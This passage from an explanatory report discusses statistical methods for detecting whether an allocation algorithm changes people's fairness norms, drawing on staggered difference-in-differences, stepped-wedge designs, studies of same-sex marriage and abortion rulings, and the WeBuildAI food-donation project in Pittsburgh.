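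Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, avoid the problem by estimating each effect separately and averaging only at the end. They group sites by launch date and define the group-time effect ATT(g, t) as the average effect, at time t, on the sites that first adopted at time g. Without adjustments for the sites' characteristics, the estimate is

ATT(g, t) = (change from g − 1 to t in group g) − (change from g − 1 to t in the comparison group)

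The starting point is the last wave before that group's launch, however long ago it was. This follows from the parallel trends assumption, which lets researchers use the comparison group's change each year in place of the change A would have had without the software. These yearly changes add up to the comparison group's total change since A's last wave before launch.

The comparison group can consist of sites that never adopt. If every site eventually adopts, it can consist of those that have not done so yet. Sites that already use the software are never in the comparison group. In the example, the three calculations are

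- A in wave 2: (2 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 2
- A in wave 3: (6 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 6
- B in wave 3: (2 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 2

All three are correct. Without City C, researchers could still calculate the first by using City B. They couldn't calculate the other two because nobody would be unexposed in wave 3, even though the two-city regression would still produce a number.

The researchers then have to decide how to average the effects. Weighting every city and wave equally gives 3.3 points. Averaging within each city first gives 4 for A and 2 for B, or 3 overall. Averaging by length of use gives 2 points in the first year and 6 in the second, which is the most useful summary for a study of drift because it shows whether the change is growing. Averages by calendar year are also useful, for example if the network updates the software every spring. Residents of later cities then first encounter a different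 version, which may change their first-year effect.

Estimating the effects separately does not make parallel trends more likely to hold. Callaway and Sant'Anna applied their method to state minimum wages and teenage employment in the United States from 2001 to 2007. A simple comparison suggested that higher minimum wages reduced employment, but employment trends had differed before the increases. A two-way regression that allowed each region its own yearly changes showed no reduction. Their own method, which compared states with similar characteristics, showed a slightly smaller reduction than the simple comparison. A test still gave evidence against parallel trends, and Callaway and Sant'Anna advise caution about the result.

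The method also assumes that a site keeps the system once it adopts it. A city that suspends the software for six months fits neither group, since its residents have already experienced the deliveries. Researchers could end the analysis for that city at the suspension, or treat the suspension as a separate test of what happens when a system is withdrawn.

### Plotting the effect by years of use

An event-study plot shows the estimated effect by time since launch. Researchers set the last wave before each city's launch to zero as the baseline. Points to the right show how far the exposed cities have moved since relative to the comparison cities, and points to the left show how the two groups differed in earlier waves. If the two groups had been changing together before launch, the earlier points should be near zero.

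*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) uses this approach to study open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, at different times. It averages the effects by time since adoption and checks for parallel trends before adoption. The outcomes concern code rather than norms, but a food network could analyse its survey in the same way.

The shape of the plot can help explain a change. If agreement jumps in the launch year and then returns to its old level, publicity is a likely cause. A slow rise over several years fits better with people adapting to the deliveries, although it could also come from newcomers replacing residents who leave.

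The plot can show a misleading slope when different cities contribute to different parts of it. Suppose the software immediately raises agreement by 6 points in A and 2 points in B, and neither effect changes afterwards. The launch-year average is 4 points. Only A has used the software long enough to have a second-year estimate, which is 6, so the effect seems to grow even though it is constant in both cities. Researchers can check for this by redrawing the plot with only the cities they can observe in every year shown, which here leaves A, with 6 points in both years.

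If the plot has eight points, each with its own 95% confidence interval, the probability that at least one interval misses the true value is about a third, assuming independent errors. Callaway and Sant'Anna instead calculate bands wide enough to contain the whole path of effects 95% of the time.

### Earlier trends and later doubts

A flat line before launch is often only weak evidence that the groups were following the same trend. Jonathan Roth showed in 2022 that the tests used in studies from leading economics journals could easily miss differences in trend large enough to distort the estimated effects substantially.

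The previous section's example has 1,000 wavering respondents in each group and a gap that widens by 1 point a year. A standard test on two consecutive waves would detect this divergence only about 7% of the time, and would raise a false alarm 5% of the time if the trends were parallel. Comparing waves three years apart would raise the chance of detection to about 28%.

Roth also showed that going ahead only when the test finds no problem can make the bias worse. Suppose the true gap between the two groups is 0, 1 and 2 points in three successive waves, and the software, launched just before the third, has no effect. If the researchers measure the gap accurately in the second wave, they may notice that it is widening and give up. They are more likely to continue if they happen to underestimate it, say as 0.2 points. But the second wave is also their baseline, so the same error raises the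 software's apparent effect from 1 point to 1.8.

Ashesh Rambachan and Roth proposed in 2023 that researchers report how the conclusion depends on the size of the departure from parallel trends, instead of treating the test as pass or fail. The previous section's calculation, which allowed the groups to diverge by up to a point a year, is a simple version of this. Their method bases the limit on what happened before launch.

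Suppose the gap was growing by 1 point a year before launch, and the estimated effects are 2 points in the first year and 6 in the second. One approach is to assume that, apart from the system's effect, the gap changes in any later year by no more than its largest yearly change before launch, in either direction. The error is then at most 1 point after one year and 2 points after two, so the first-year effect is between 1 and 3 points and the second-year effect is between 4 and 8. The second-year range would include zero only if the later changes could be three times as large as the earlier ones.

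Another approach is to assume that the earlier trend would have continued fairly smoothly. If it had continued exactly, the effects would be 2 − 1 = 1 point and 6 − 2 = 4 points. If its slope could have changed by up to half a point each year, the effects would be between 0.5 and 1.5 points and between 2.5 and 5.5 points. Allowing for sampling error would widen all these ranges.

The choice between the two approaches depends on what caused the earlier divergence. A slow change, such as younger residents moving in, would probably continue in the same direction, so smoothness is a reasonable assumption. Local scandals and election campaigns are temporary, and the effects of past ones are a better guide to how large the next effect might be than to its direction. Neither approach protects against a new kind of event that coincides with the launch.

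### Launches that people see coming

Group-time estimates also require that residents don't react before their own city's launch. *Difference-in-Differences when Parallel Trends Holds Conditional on Covariates* (2024) states this as an assumption that the treatment has no effect on outcomes in earlier periods. A staggered rollout makes this assumption harder to satisfy, because people in the later cities can watch what happens in the earlier ones and may know when their own city will launch.

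In the example with Cities A and B, suppose that half of the first-year effect in B comes a year early, when residents hear about the plan. B's values are then 0, 1 and 2 instead of 0, 0 and 2. A's first-year effect appears to be 2 − 1 = 1 point, half the true figure, because B, its comparison city, has already risen by 1 point. B's first-year effect, measured against City C, also appears to be 1 point instead of 2, because B's baseline has risen by the same amount.

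Such reactions can begin before a decision is official, as happened when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights in the United States. The Court issued its decision on 24 June 2022, but a draft had leaked in May. *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, an article in the magazine Behavioral Scientist by members of the research team, reports that participants' estimates of how many Americans supported legal abortion had already risen by the time they were surveyed after the leak. A baseline survey taken in early June, before the ruling, would have missed this change.

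Researchers can count exposure from the announcement instead of the launch. A waiting city then stops being a valid comparison as soon as its residents learn that the software is coming. If the network announces the full schedule on the first day, it may leave no valid comparison cities. Announcing each launch only a few weeks ahead would preserve more of them, although residents might reasonably object to learning so late about a system that decides where food goes.

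### A handful of cities

A survey of 1,000 people in each city can look far more precise than it is, because residents of the same city share a mayor, newspapers and local scandals. Suppose such local influences shift each city's average between waves with a standard deviation of 2 points, regardless of the software. With one exposed and one comparison city, the difference between their changes would be within 5.5 points of zero about 95% of the time, even if the software had no effect and the researchers surveyed every resident. With ten cities in each group, that range shrinks to about 1.8 points either side of zero. Surveying fewer people per city in more cities is therefore often a better use of money.

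Researchers usually adjust for this by calculating standard errors that treat each city, rather than each resident, as an independent unit. The standard calculation needs many cities, and with only a few it tends to make the results look too certain.

If the launch order was random, researchers can instead use a randomization test, which works with a small number of cities. They estimate the effect using the actual order, then repeat the calculation for every other order that could have occurred. If the software had no effect, the estimate from the actual order should not stand out from the others. Four cities launching one at a time have 24 possible orders, so even if the actual order gives the largest estimate, the p-value is 1/24, or about 4%. Three cities have only six possible orders, so the p-value can't fall below 1/6, or about 17%, however large the effect is. Six cities launching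 in pairs have 90 possible orders, which allows a p-value as low as about 1%.

In most rollouts, managers choose the order. The calculation then depends on assuming that their choices were unrelated to how opinions were changing, which may be no easier to defend than parallel trends.

### Drawing lots for the order

A stepped-wedge trial makes the order random by design. Every site starts without the system, and a lottery decides when each one gets it. Medical researchers use the design when they expect to give everyone a treatment but can't do so all at once. In the Gambia in the 1980s, for example, health teams introduced a hepatitis B vaccine to different areas in random order. With four cities, a trial of the food software might have this schedule:

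| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Wave 4 | Wave 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First city drawn | waiting | in use | in use | in use | in use |
| Second | waiting | waiting | in use | in use | in use |
| Third | waiting | waiting | waiting | in use | in use |
| Fourth | waiting | waiting | waiting | waiting | in use |

The lottery prevents directors from starting where residents already care most about distance. With only four cities, the lottery could still put an unusual city first by chance, but recalculating over every possible order allows for that. The network also loses nothing by using a lottery if it could only convert one city a year anyway, and residents may find a lottery fairer than letting the head office choose the order.

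Randomising launch dates doesn't fix the two-way regression. If cities A and B had drawn lots for their dates, β would still be 0. Researchers running a stepped-wedge trial therefore need to compare each city with cities that haven't launched yet, or use a model that lets the effect vary with length of exposure.

The number of waiting cities falls from three in the second wave to one in the fourth and none in the fifth. By the fifth wave, the first city is in its fourth year with the software, but nobody can say how its residents would have answered without it. If opinions rise everywhere that year, either the software or a national event could be the cause. The trial can measure the effect of at most three years of exposure, and that estimate compares only two cities.

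This is a serious limitation for studies of fairness norms, since the longest-term effects may be the most important. Launching every two years instead of every year would roughly double the longest exposure that researchers could measure. The network could also leave a few randomly chosen cities without the software until the study ends, though that might be hard to justify if the software is clearly delivering more food. Researchers could instead assume that the effect stops growing after, say, two years, so that the earliest cities can serve as comparisons again, but whether it does is one of the questions the trial is supposed to investigate.

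### Marriage laws, state by state

Researchers have more evidence about how norms respond to laws than about how they respond to allocation systems. Same-sex marriage in the United States is a useful case because states legalised it on different dates over 11 years, before the Supreme Court extended it nationwide in *Obergefell v. Hodges* in June 2015.

*Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced implicit and explicit antigay bias* (Ofosu, Chambers and colleagues, 2019) analysed 949,664 responses given between 2005 and 2016 by visitors to Project Implicit, a website that offers tests of bias. Explicit bias is what people report about their own feelings. Researchers infer implicit bias from how quickly people associate words and images in a timed task, which makes it harder to give an answer just because it sounds good. The researchers located respondents by state and compared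 trends in bias before and after each state legalised same-sex marriage.

Both kinds of bias were already falling before legalisation. In Washington, D.C., and the 35 states that legalised same-sex marriage before the federal ruling, bias then fell faster, at roughly double the previous rate according to Courthouse News. In the 15 states where same-sex marriage became legal only through the federal ruling, bias rose immediately afterwards.

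Comparing average bias before and after legalisation would have been misleading, since bias would have been lower afterwards even if the earlier trend had continued. Comparing the rate of decline before and after deals with this, but a nationwide change in the rate could still be mistaken for an effect of the law. Suppose bias fell by 1 point a year throughout the country until 2012 and by 2 points a year after that. Any state that legalised same-sex marriage around 2013 would show a doubling in the rate, whether or not its law had any influence. Researchers can test for this by comparing each state with states that had not yet legalised same-sex marriage.

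The results from the other 15 states count against a purely national explanation, because a national cause should have produced the same acceleration there. But those states were already different, which is partly why they had no local laws. Eric Hehman, the study's senior author, suggested that support in those states may not have reached a tipping point. In McGill University's announcement of the study, he also said there was some evidence that the laws had changed bias, but that the effect might run in both directions. A legislature may act because opinion is already changing quickly, just as the food network might start in cities where residents have begun to complain about long drives.

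A two-way regression also handles a change in the rate poorly. If a law reduces bias by 1 extra point each year, its effect is 1 point in the first year and 2 in the second. With the launch dates of Cities A and B, the average effect would be 1.3 points, but the regression would estimate 0.5.

The mix of people taking the test may also have changed. Visitors to Project Implicit are not a representative sample, and a new marriage law might attract more sympathetic people to a test about antigay bias. Ofosu and colleagues also used 10,870 responses from the 2008, 2012 and 2016 American National Election Studies, a long-running national survey. They report consistent results across five outcome measures, which makes this explanation less likely.

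However, Psychology in Action's *Same-Sex Marriage in the United States* describes a 2024 review by Benjamin Karney and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, which found no evidence of a backlash in attitudes towards same-sex marriage. Both findings could be right, because bias against gay people is different from opposition to same-sex marriage, and a reaction in the months after a ruling could fade. Researchers studying the food software would similarly need to keep collecting data for several years after the last launch before calling any change drift.

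If the backlash was real, it suggests that people may react differently to a system their own city chose than to one imposed on it. Suppose the food software raises agreement by 4 points in cities that asked for it and lowers it by 4 points in the same number of cities where the head office insisted on it. The average effect would be zero, even though norms had changed in every city. Researchers should therefore record how each city came to adopt the software and report the two groups separately.

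Opinion can also change without moving the average in any group of cities. *Perceived psychosocial impacts of legalized same-sex marriage* summarises a theory by Flores and Barclay, who distinguish four possible responses to changes in marriage law: backlash, growing legitimacy, polarisation, and a consensus in which the law reflects existing attitudes without altering them. Polarisation and consensus can produce the same average, which is another reason to report the spread of answers.

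### What people think everyone else thinks

Ofosu and colleagues measured people's own biases, which correspond to the personal half of a fairness norm. In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, Tankard and Paluck (2017) also measured perceived norms, meaning what people believed about other Americans' support for same-sex marriage.

Their first study, run before the *Obergefell* ruling, was an experiment with more than 1,600 participants. Some read an article saying experts thought a ruling in favour of same-sex marriage was very likely, while others read that it was very unlikely. Those who expected a favourable ruling thought other people were more supportive, and were more supportive themselves.

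The second study followed 1,063 people through the real ruling, with five survey waves from March to late July 2015. Immediately after the ruling, both liberals' and conservatives' estimates of public support rose sharply, but their own opinions did not reliably change. The researchers found the same pattern when they compared different people before and after the ruling, so the result does not seem to depend on asking the same participants repeatedly.

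The ruling applied to the whole country on one day, so the second study had no unexposed group. The evidence that the ruling caused the change is the sudden jump right after it, which a slow national trend would be unlikely to produce. The same method would be much less convincing for a norm that changed gradually over two years with the food software. It also can't separate the ruling's effect from that of the celebrations and news coverage that followed.

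If the food survey measured only how much residents think need *should* count, it would miss a change like the one after *Obergefell*, because residents could change their beliefs about their neighbours' views without changing their own.

Participants' own attitudes changed in the experiment, after they read an article about a possible ruling, but not after the actual ruling. People in the experiment may have guessed what the researchers were looking for, or participants may have largely expected the real ruling already. Either way, surveys that ask people to imagine living under an algorithm may be a poor guide to how their standards would change if they did.

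Four weeks is too short to rule out a later change in personal opinions. Margaret Tankard points out that people's opinions are tied to their other views, such as religious ones, which makes them slower to change. The Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms* adds that earlier research found perceived norms can shift personal attitudes over time. Perceptions may therefore have changed first and attitudes later, which would reconcile the study with Ofosu and colleagues' evidence from 12 years of responses. But the two studies used different people and questions, so they don't establish that sequence. To test it, researchers would have to ask the same people about their perceptions of norms and their own attitudes for several years.

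Some evidence that individuals changed their attitudes comes from Iowa, where the state's Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage in 2009. Kreitzer, Hamilton and Tolbert used telephone interviews with the same people before and after the decision, and concluded that the court's signal of a new norm had pressured some of them to change their attitudes. The study had no comparison state, however, so some of those changes may be ordinary wavering.

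Perceived norms don't always move in the direction of a decision. Perceived support for legal abortion rose after the 2022 leak, even though the Court was about to remove the constitutional right to it. The rise was about half the size of the one after *Obergefell*. The team that had studied *Obergefell* was tracking about 3,000 people, and their personal opinions did not change. The researchers suggest that people were responding to protests and angry posts more than to the decision itself. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How the Supreme Court's Abortion Ruling Played* reports that the ruling had its largest effect on attitudes towards the Court, which were already polarised, while support for legal abortion stayed at around 60%.

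A food survey could find the same combination. If the launch provokes demonstrations outside the depots, residents may trust the network less and conclude that their neighbours care more about need than they had realised, without changing their own standard. In another city, where nobody protests, residents might assume that everyone approves of the same software. Researchers would need to record the public reaction in each city as carefully as the launch date, because otherwise identical software could seem to have opposite effects in the two cities.

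## Community-built allocation models for food donation

The invented food network resembles 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh that matches surplus food from shops and caterers with charities such as shelters and food pantries. Volunteers deliver the food in their own cars. When the organisation wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, researchers asked the people involved to build it. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how, over a year, donors, charities, volunteers and staff each made a model of who should receive a donation, and each model's output then counted as its maker's vote.

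The researchers recorded people's standards in unusual detail and saw some of them change while people were building the algorithm. These changes suggest that the method of asking affects the standard people report. They are not evidence of a deployment effect, because the algorithm had not yet been used.

### Decisions made in a hurry

Before the project, a few dispatchers placed every donation by hand, each handling more than 100 on a busy day. They often chose whatever was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services* (Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, 2017) reports earlier interviews with 31 people, including the manager who made the decisions at the time. She admitted that she might favour a charity because it answered the phone or because a child there had smiled at her.

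The interviewers described three ways to choose among charities that could use a donation. The algorithm could pick the nearest one, give them all an equal chance, or give a better chance to those in greater need. Three of the five volunteers thought equal chances were fairest, one preferred need and one preferred distance. None of the donors preferred equal chances.

Most of the charities' staff initially favoured need. When the interviewers asked them to rank the factors that might measure it, three declined. One said it was impossible to know whether someone who had been hungry for ten years should come before someone hungry for ten weeks. Surveying people only about the principle would have shown broad support for need, and surveying them later about what counts as need might have seemed to show that support collapsing.

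### A model of one person

The WeBuildAI project had 23 participants, counting one couple who took part together: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. All the staff who oversaw matching took part, and the others answered an email from 412 Food Rescue. Nearly everyone was white. The researchers did not include the people who eat the food, who usually don't know how it reaches them, and relied on staff at the recipient organisations to represent their interests.

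Each potential recipient had up to eight features:

- the volunteer's travel time;
- the number of people the organisation served;
- access to food, household income and the poverty rate in its clients' neighbourhood;
- the time since its last donation and the number it had received in three months;
- whether the food on offer was a common type, such as bread, or an uncommon one, such as meat.

The researchers chose the factors that people had mentioned most often in the earlier interviews and for which reliable data existed. They left out addresses and types of organisation, because participants might have guessed the clients' race, gender or age from them.

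In the first session, which lasted an hour, a computer generated 40 to 50 pairs of recipients at random. Participants chose who should get the donation in each pair and explained their thinking aloud. The researchers then fitted an individual model to each person's answers. It assumes that when someone compares two recipients, the value they see in each one is

value = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + error

Each x is a feature, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and each β is the weight the person gives it. The error follows a bell curve and takes a new value every time, which allows for ordinary wavering on close calls. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the probability of choosing recipient A over recipient B is

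P(A) = Φ((score of A − score of B) / √2)

A recipient's score is its value without the error, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. Suppose a participant gives poverty a weight of 3 and travel time a weight of −2. Charity A has a poverty value of 0.8 and a travel value of 0.6, so it scores 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2. Charity B has values of 0.3 and 0.1, so it scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. With a difference of 0.5, the model predicts that this participant will choose A about 64% of the time. Fitting starts from the participant's answers and searches for the weights that best account for them.

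In the second session, participants wrote their own rules by giving points to each feature, for example up to 30 for a long wait since the last donation. They then tried the rules on three to five new pairs and adjusted them. Fifteen people completed a set of rules. Thirteen participants then made another 50 to 100 paired choices to retrain the first model, because writing rules had changed or clarified their views.

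Before the third session, all participants answered the same 50 new pairs, and the researchers tested both models against those answers. A researcher then showed each participant graphs of the two models, labelled only "X" and "Y", and went through every pair where the models' predictions differed from each other or from the participant's answer. The participant then picked one model to represent them. Ten people picked the model fitted to their choices, and five picked the model made from their own rules.

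Fourteen participants answered enough questions for the researchers to calculate how often each model predicted their choices:

| | Model fitted to choices | Written rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 14 | 83% | 78% |
| F3, a staff member | 92% | 86% |
| R2, from a recipient organisation | 90% | 76% |
| V5, a volunteer | 56% | 80% |
| V6, a volunteer | 68% | 88% |

The comparison favours the fitted model because the test uses the same kind of question it was trained on. For many participants, the fitted model was also the one they had worked on most recently. R2 chose his written rules even though they predicted his answers less well. He thought people should set policy by deciding on principles. He didn't trust his case-by-case choices, so he thought a model that matched them more closely was reproducing his mistakes.

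Eight participants left after one or two sessions because their schedules or jobs had changed. Their models stayed in the final algorithm, so about a third of the models reflected what people thought early in the process, before the later reviews.

### Counting the votes

The algorithm uses the Borda rule to combine the models. Under this voting method, each voter ranks every option. If there are m options, the one in position k gets m − k points from that voter. With three options, the top choice gets 2 points, the next gets 1 and the last gets none. The option with the most total points wins.

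All but one participant thought that some groups should have more influence than others. Participants wanted staff to have the most because staff ran the operation and knew the whole of it. The average of their suggestions gave staff 46% of the vote, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. The researchers divided each group's votes equally among its members, so each of the three employees' models had about 15 votes out of 100 and each of the eight recipient models had 3.

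In an invented vote, the models within each group agree, and three charities could take a delivery:

| Group | Votes | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Pantry, Shelter, Youth club |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Shelter, Youth club, Pantry |
| Volunteers | 19 | Shelter, Pantry, Youth club |
| Donors | 11 | Youth club, Pantry, Shelter |

The points are

- Pantry: 46 × 2 + 24 × 0 + 19 × 1 + 11 × 1 = 122
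- Shelter: 46 × 1 + 24 × 2 + 19 × 2 + 11 × 0 = 132
- Youth club: 46 × 0 + 24 × 1 + 19 × 0 + 11 × 2 = 46

The shelter wins under the Borda rule because staff rank it second, while recipient organisations rank the pantry last. If only first choices counted, the pantry would win with 46 votes to the shelter's 43.

Now suppose the youth club is closed that afternoon. With two options left, staff and donors prefer the pantry and the other groups prefer the shelter, so the pantry wins by 57 points to 43. The recommendation has changed, although every group still ranks the pantry and the shelter in the same order. Researchers therefore can't infer a change in people's standards from a change in an algorithm's recommendations. They would have to compare the individual models, or use the old and new models to rank the same set of charities.

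Dispatchers make the final decision. The algorithm shows them the twelve highest-ranked organisations, with each one's Borda score and its average ranking by each group. Almost all participants wanted a person to decide, because a dispatcher might have information the algorithm lacked. They also approved of the voting method, but some of this approval is weak evidence that it was the best one. Three people said they had trouble thinking of an alternative, and R2 accepted the method partly for that reason.

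### Rules and cases

F3, who worked at 412 Food Rescue, wrote rules that favoured organisations whose clients had low incomes or lived in poor neighbourhoods. When she chose between pairs of recipients, she thought of her daily work and paid more attention to travel time. She liked the rules as a way to push herself beyond operational thinking, but she eventually selected the model fitted to those choices because she judged that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

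Lee and colleagues suggest that writing rules encourages people to think abstractly about ideals, while comparing cases makes them consider emotions and practical constraints. Many participants said the paired choices felt emotional because they brought real organisations to mind. R3 found writing rules easier for that reason, and V1, a volunteer, found it "robotic".

The project was not designed to measure this effect. All participants compared cases first and then wrote rules, and most then compared cases again, so the effect of the method is hard to separate from that of practice. Researchers could separate them by randomly assigning half the participants to start with rules. F3's explanation of her own answers makes an effect of the method plausible, but it doesn't show how large or common that effect is.

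If a food survey asked residents for rules before the launch and paired choices two years later, researchers could mistake even a moderate effect of the change in method for drift. If half the residents gave need a weight of 70 under both methods, and the other half gave it 70 in rules but 50 in choices, the average would fall from 70 to 60 without any change in views.

Using the same method in every wave prevents this error, but a related one is harder to avoid because living with the software may make its consequences more vivid. Before the launch, residents might answer a question about need in the abstract, as F3 did when she wrote rules. After two years of deliveries, they might answer the same question with a particular van in mind, one that arrived late with spoiled lettuce. They could then give distance more weight in the exposed cities alone, so subtracting the change in comparison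 cities would not remove the shift.

Whether to call that shift drift depends on whether a person's standard is expressed by their stated rules or by their choices. F3's choices reflected constraints that her rules left out, which is a reason to trust the choices. R2 would reply that a standard is supposed to correct what people do under pressure. Neither argument will convince everyone, so a careful survey would collect both rules and choices in every wave. If residents' rules stayed the same but they gave distance more weight in their choices, researchers could report that people had become more willing to compromise on need in particular cases but hadn't abandoned it as an ideal.

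V1's views changed differently. In the first set of choices, V1 sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. While writing rules, V1 decided that size shouldn't matter, then used the new set of choices to check whether that principle could apply consistently. Of all the changes in the project, this one looks most like the legitimate kind that Keswani and colleagues describe, because it came from reflection.

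Comparing V1's models might not reveal the change. If V1 had at first favoured large and small organisations equally often, a fitted model would have given size a weight near zero, and the weight would have stayed near zero after V1 decided to ignore size. V1's answers would have become more consistent, however, so researchers would need to measure consistency as well as weights to detect the change.

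The form of the model can hide other views too. Several participants preferred medium-sized organisations to both small and large ones. A single weight on size can't represent this, because it must favour either the largest organisations or the smallest. More flexible models captured such preferences better but predicted choices slightly less well overall, probably because there were too few answers to estimate the extra weights. A community could therefore come to prefer medium-sized organisations while its simple models barely changed.

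### Seeing other people's models

In a later session, the researchers showed participants an average model for each group, which many found reassuring. Everyone had given priority to organisations in poorer areas and in areas with less access to food, and every group's average model ranked distance among its three most important factors. But staff gave travel time and the last donation much more weight than any other factor, while the other groups spread their weights fairly evenly, except that they gave little weight to an organisation's size.

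The volunteers' models varied, and some gave recipients' needs as much weight as travel time. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives. F2, another staff member, wondered whether hearing mainly from volunteers who complained had misled her. Staff also discovered that they disagreed with each other, for example about whether to favour mid-sized or large organisations.

F2 questioned her belief about other people's standards, but her own standard may not have changed. Beliefs about others' standards are part of a fairness norm in Bicchieri's sense. Her doubt could still affect how she allocates food, since a dispatcher who thinks volunteers object to long drives may avoid assigning them. A study of a real deployment would have to record whether people saw each other's models, because publishing the models could change expectations even if the algorithm's recommendations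 had no effect.

The same information lowered one person's trust in 412 Food Rescue. V6 saw that staff gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, which mattered most to her, and concluded that the organisation had different principles from hers. She still trusted the algorithm, and she called it fair because so many people had helped to build it. A survey with a single question about trust would have missed the difference between her trust in the algorithm and her trust in the organisation.

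Most participants' trust rose. They all said that the effort to include different groups and put fairness first had made them see the algorithm and the organisation as fairer. V1 had doubted that an algorithm could help with such complicated decisions but ended up trusting it wholeheartedly. Eight participants came to see the organisation more positively, and four said they felt more motivated to work with it.

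These are mainly changes in perceived fairness rather than in people's standards, and the reasons people gave had little to do with who would receive food. D2, a donor, thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers building it. He might have judged the same software differently if the organisation had given it to him with no introduction.

### A test on old donations

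The researchers tested the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had already allocated between March and August 2018. For each one, they removed organisations that couldn't take the food or weren't open long enough, then let the 23 models vote on the rest. They compared the results with what the dispatchers had done and with a program that picked recipients at random:

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm | Random choice |
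|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 | 32 |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 | – |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 | – |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% | – |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles | – |

The Gini index measures inequality on a scale from 0, if every organisation received the same number of donations, to 100, if one organisation received them all. The half of the organisations that received the least got about 5% of the donations when dispatchers allocated them, and would have got about 20% under the algorithm. The algorithm would have spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas without requiring longer drives.

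This is good evidence that the algorithm would have recommended a more equal distribution. It is weaker evidence of what would have happened in practice, because the simulation could not predict which charities would have refused a delivery or which recommendations a dispatcher would have overruled. It is no evidence of how the new distribution would have affected people's standards, since nobody received any food because of it. Lee and colleagues named field deployment as their next step, partly to study long-term effects.

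The changes during the year of model-building can't fill that gap. Participants spent several hours thinking about food allocation, argued with themselves aloud, talked to researchers and saw what other people believed. If their standards changed, participation was the first cause to suspect. Residents who only live in a city that uses the software would experience almost none of this.

The study also had no comparison group, and some participants might have changed their answers over a year even without the project. The pairs in the study were not designed to separate such changes from wavering. The interviews about trust asked people to describe how their attitudes had changed, so the answers depended partly on memory and perhaps on politeness towards the interviewers. Only 15 of the 23 participants completed every individual session. The paper attributes the other departures to changes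 in schedules and jobs rather than dissatisfaction, but people who enjoyed the work may still have found it easier to make time.

The researchers could have learned more about the effects of participation with a modest addition to the project, by recruiting twice as many people, randomly choosing who would build models, and asking everyone the same questions at the start and end of the year. To estimate the effect of deployment, they would still have needed an algorithm in use and people who were exposed to it but had not helped build it.

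People who had no part in designing a community-built system may matter most for its future, because the original participants eventually leave and newcomers inherit their rules. Newcomers could accept the rules because a fair process produced them, or resent having had no say. We can't tell which from studying only the original participants.

### What dispatchers use now

412 Food Rescue and similar organisations in other cities use a platform called Food Rescue Hero, which added a searchable map of charities in October 2023. Its developers had interviewed the organisations that use it about what would help them place food, and all of them asked for a map first. In 2024, the platform added Suggested Nonprofits, a tool that recommends recipients for each donation.

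Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* traces the organization's allocation tool to research with Min Kyung Lee, who led the WeBuildAI project, and Jonathan Lynn. The tool first removes charities that are closed or can't accept the type of food. It then ranks the rest, moving a charity up if it is close to the donor or hasn't received food for a while. A dispatcher makes the final choice. The description doesn't mention individual models or a vote, so the current tool seems to have kept several factors from the research but not the method for combining people's views about them.

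The two systems also treat equity differently. In WeBuildAI, equity meant giving more to organisations with greater need, and the models could use poverty, income and access to food. Suggested Nonprofits' developers considered data on food insecurity by postal area, but left it out because coverage was uneven across the cities in the network. They hope to add it if national standards emerge. For now, the tool promotes equity mainly by favouring charities that have waited longer, though a charity in a wealthy area can have waited as long as one in a poor area.

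That difference could cause response shift among the tool's users. 412 Food Rescue's lead dispatch coordinator praises it for spreading donations to newer or underserved nonprofits and for making it easier to train new employees with a focus on equity. A dispatcher who learns the job this way might come to use "equity" to mean taking turns, where an earlier colleague meant serving the poorest first. If both said that equity was very important, a survey would miss this change. Researchers would see it if they asked both dispatchers to choose between a poor neighbourhood that received food last week and a richer one that has waited two months.

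Hannah Ridge, Food Rescue Hero's director of partner success, reports that deliveries to the quarter of sites that had received the fewest have doubled since the tool's launch. The organisation is describing its own product, and there is no comparison group. Some of the increase would probably have happened anyway. A pantry might have been in the lowest quarter because its refrigerator was broken that season, and its deliveries would have recovered once the refrigerator was repaired. Growth in the total amount of donated food could also have raised the numbers. Even if the tool caused the whole increase, that would show a change in where food goes, not in what anyone considers fair.

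A brief search found no published results from a field deployment of the voting algorithm, and no later round in which the original participants rebuilt their models, though either may exist. Other research at 412 Food Rescue has deployed AI for different purposes. *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* concerns the uncertainty of relying on volunteers. *RescueLens*, by Raman, Tang and colleagues, describes a tool that has sorted volunteers' comments since May 2025 and suggests which donors and recipients the staff should contact about problems.

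The comments provide limited evidence of drift. 412 Food Rescue has collected them since 2018, so they cover several years before and after the launch of Suggested Nonprofits, but the archive holds 14,439 comments from more than 200,000 trips, or about one for every fourteen. The seven categories that Raman and colleagues use cover matters such as missing food, closed pantries and bad directions, but not whether the right charity received the delivery. A fall in complaints about long drives could mean that volunteers had come to accept the drives, that the drives had become shorter, or that the people who minded had stopped volunteering.

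### Food banks that bid

Unlike the Pittsburgh project, Feeding America, a national network of more than 200 food banks, has an allocation system that people have lived with for years. Food banks store donated food and supply it to local pantries and shelters. Until 2005, they waited in a queue, and when one reached the front, Feeding America offered it a truckload of whatever was available. Since then, food banks have bid for truckloads with an artificial currency called shares, which they can't spend on anything else. Food banks that serve more people in need receive more shares.

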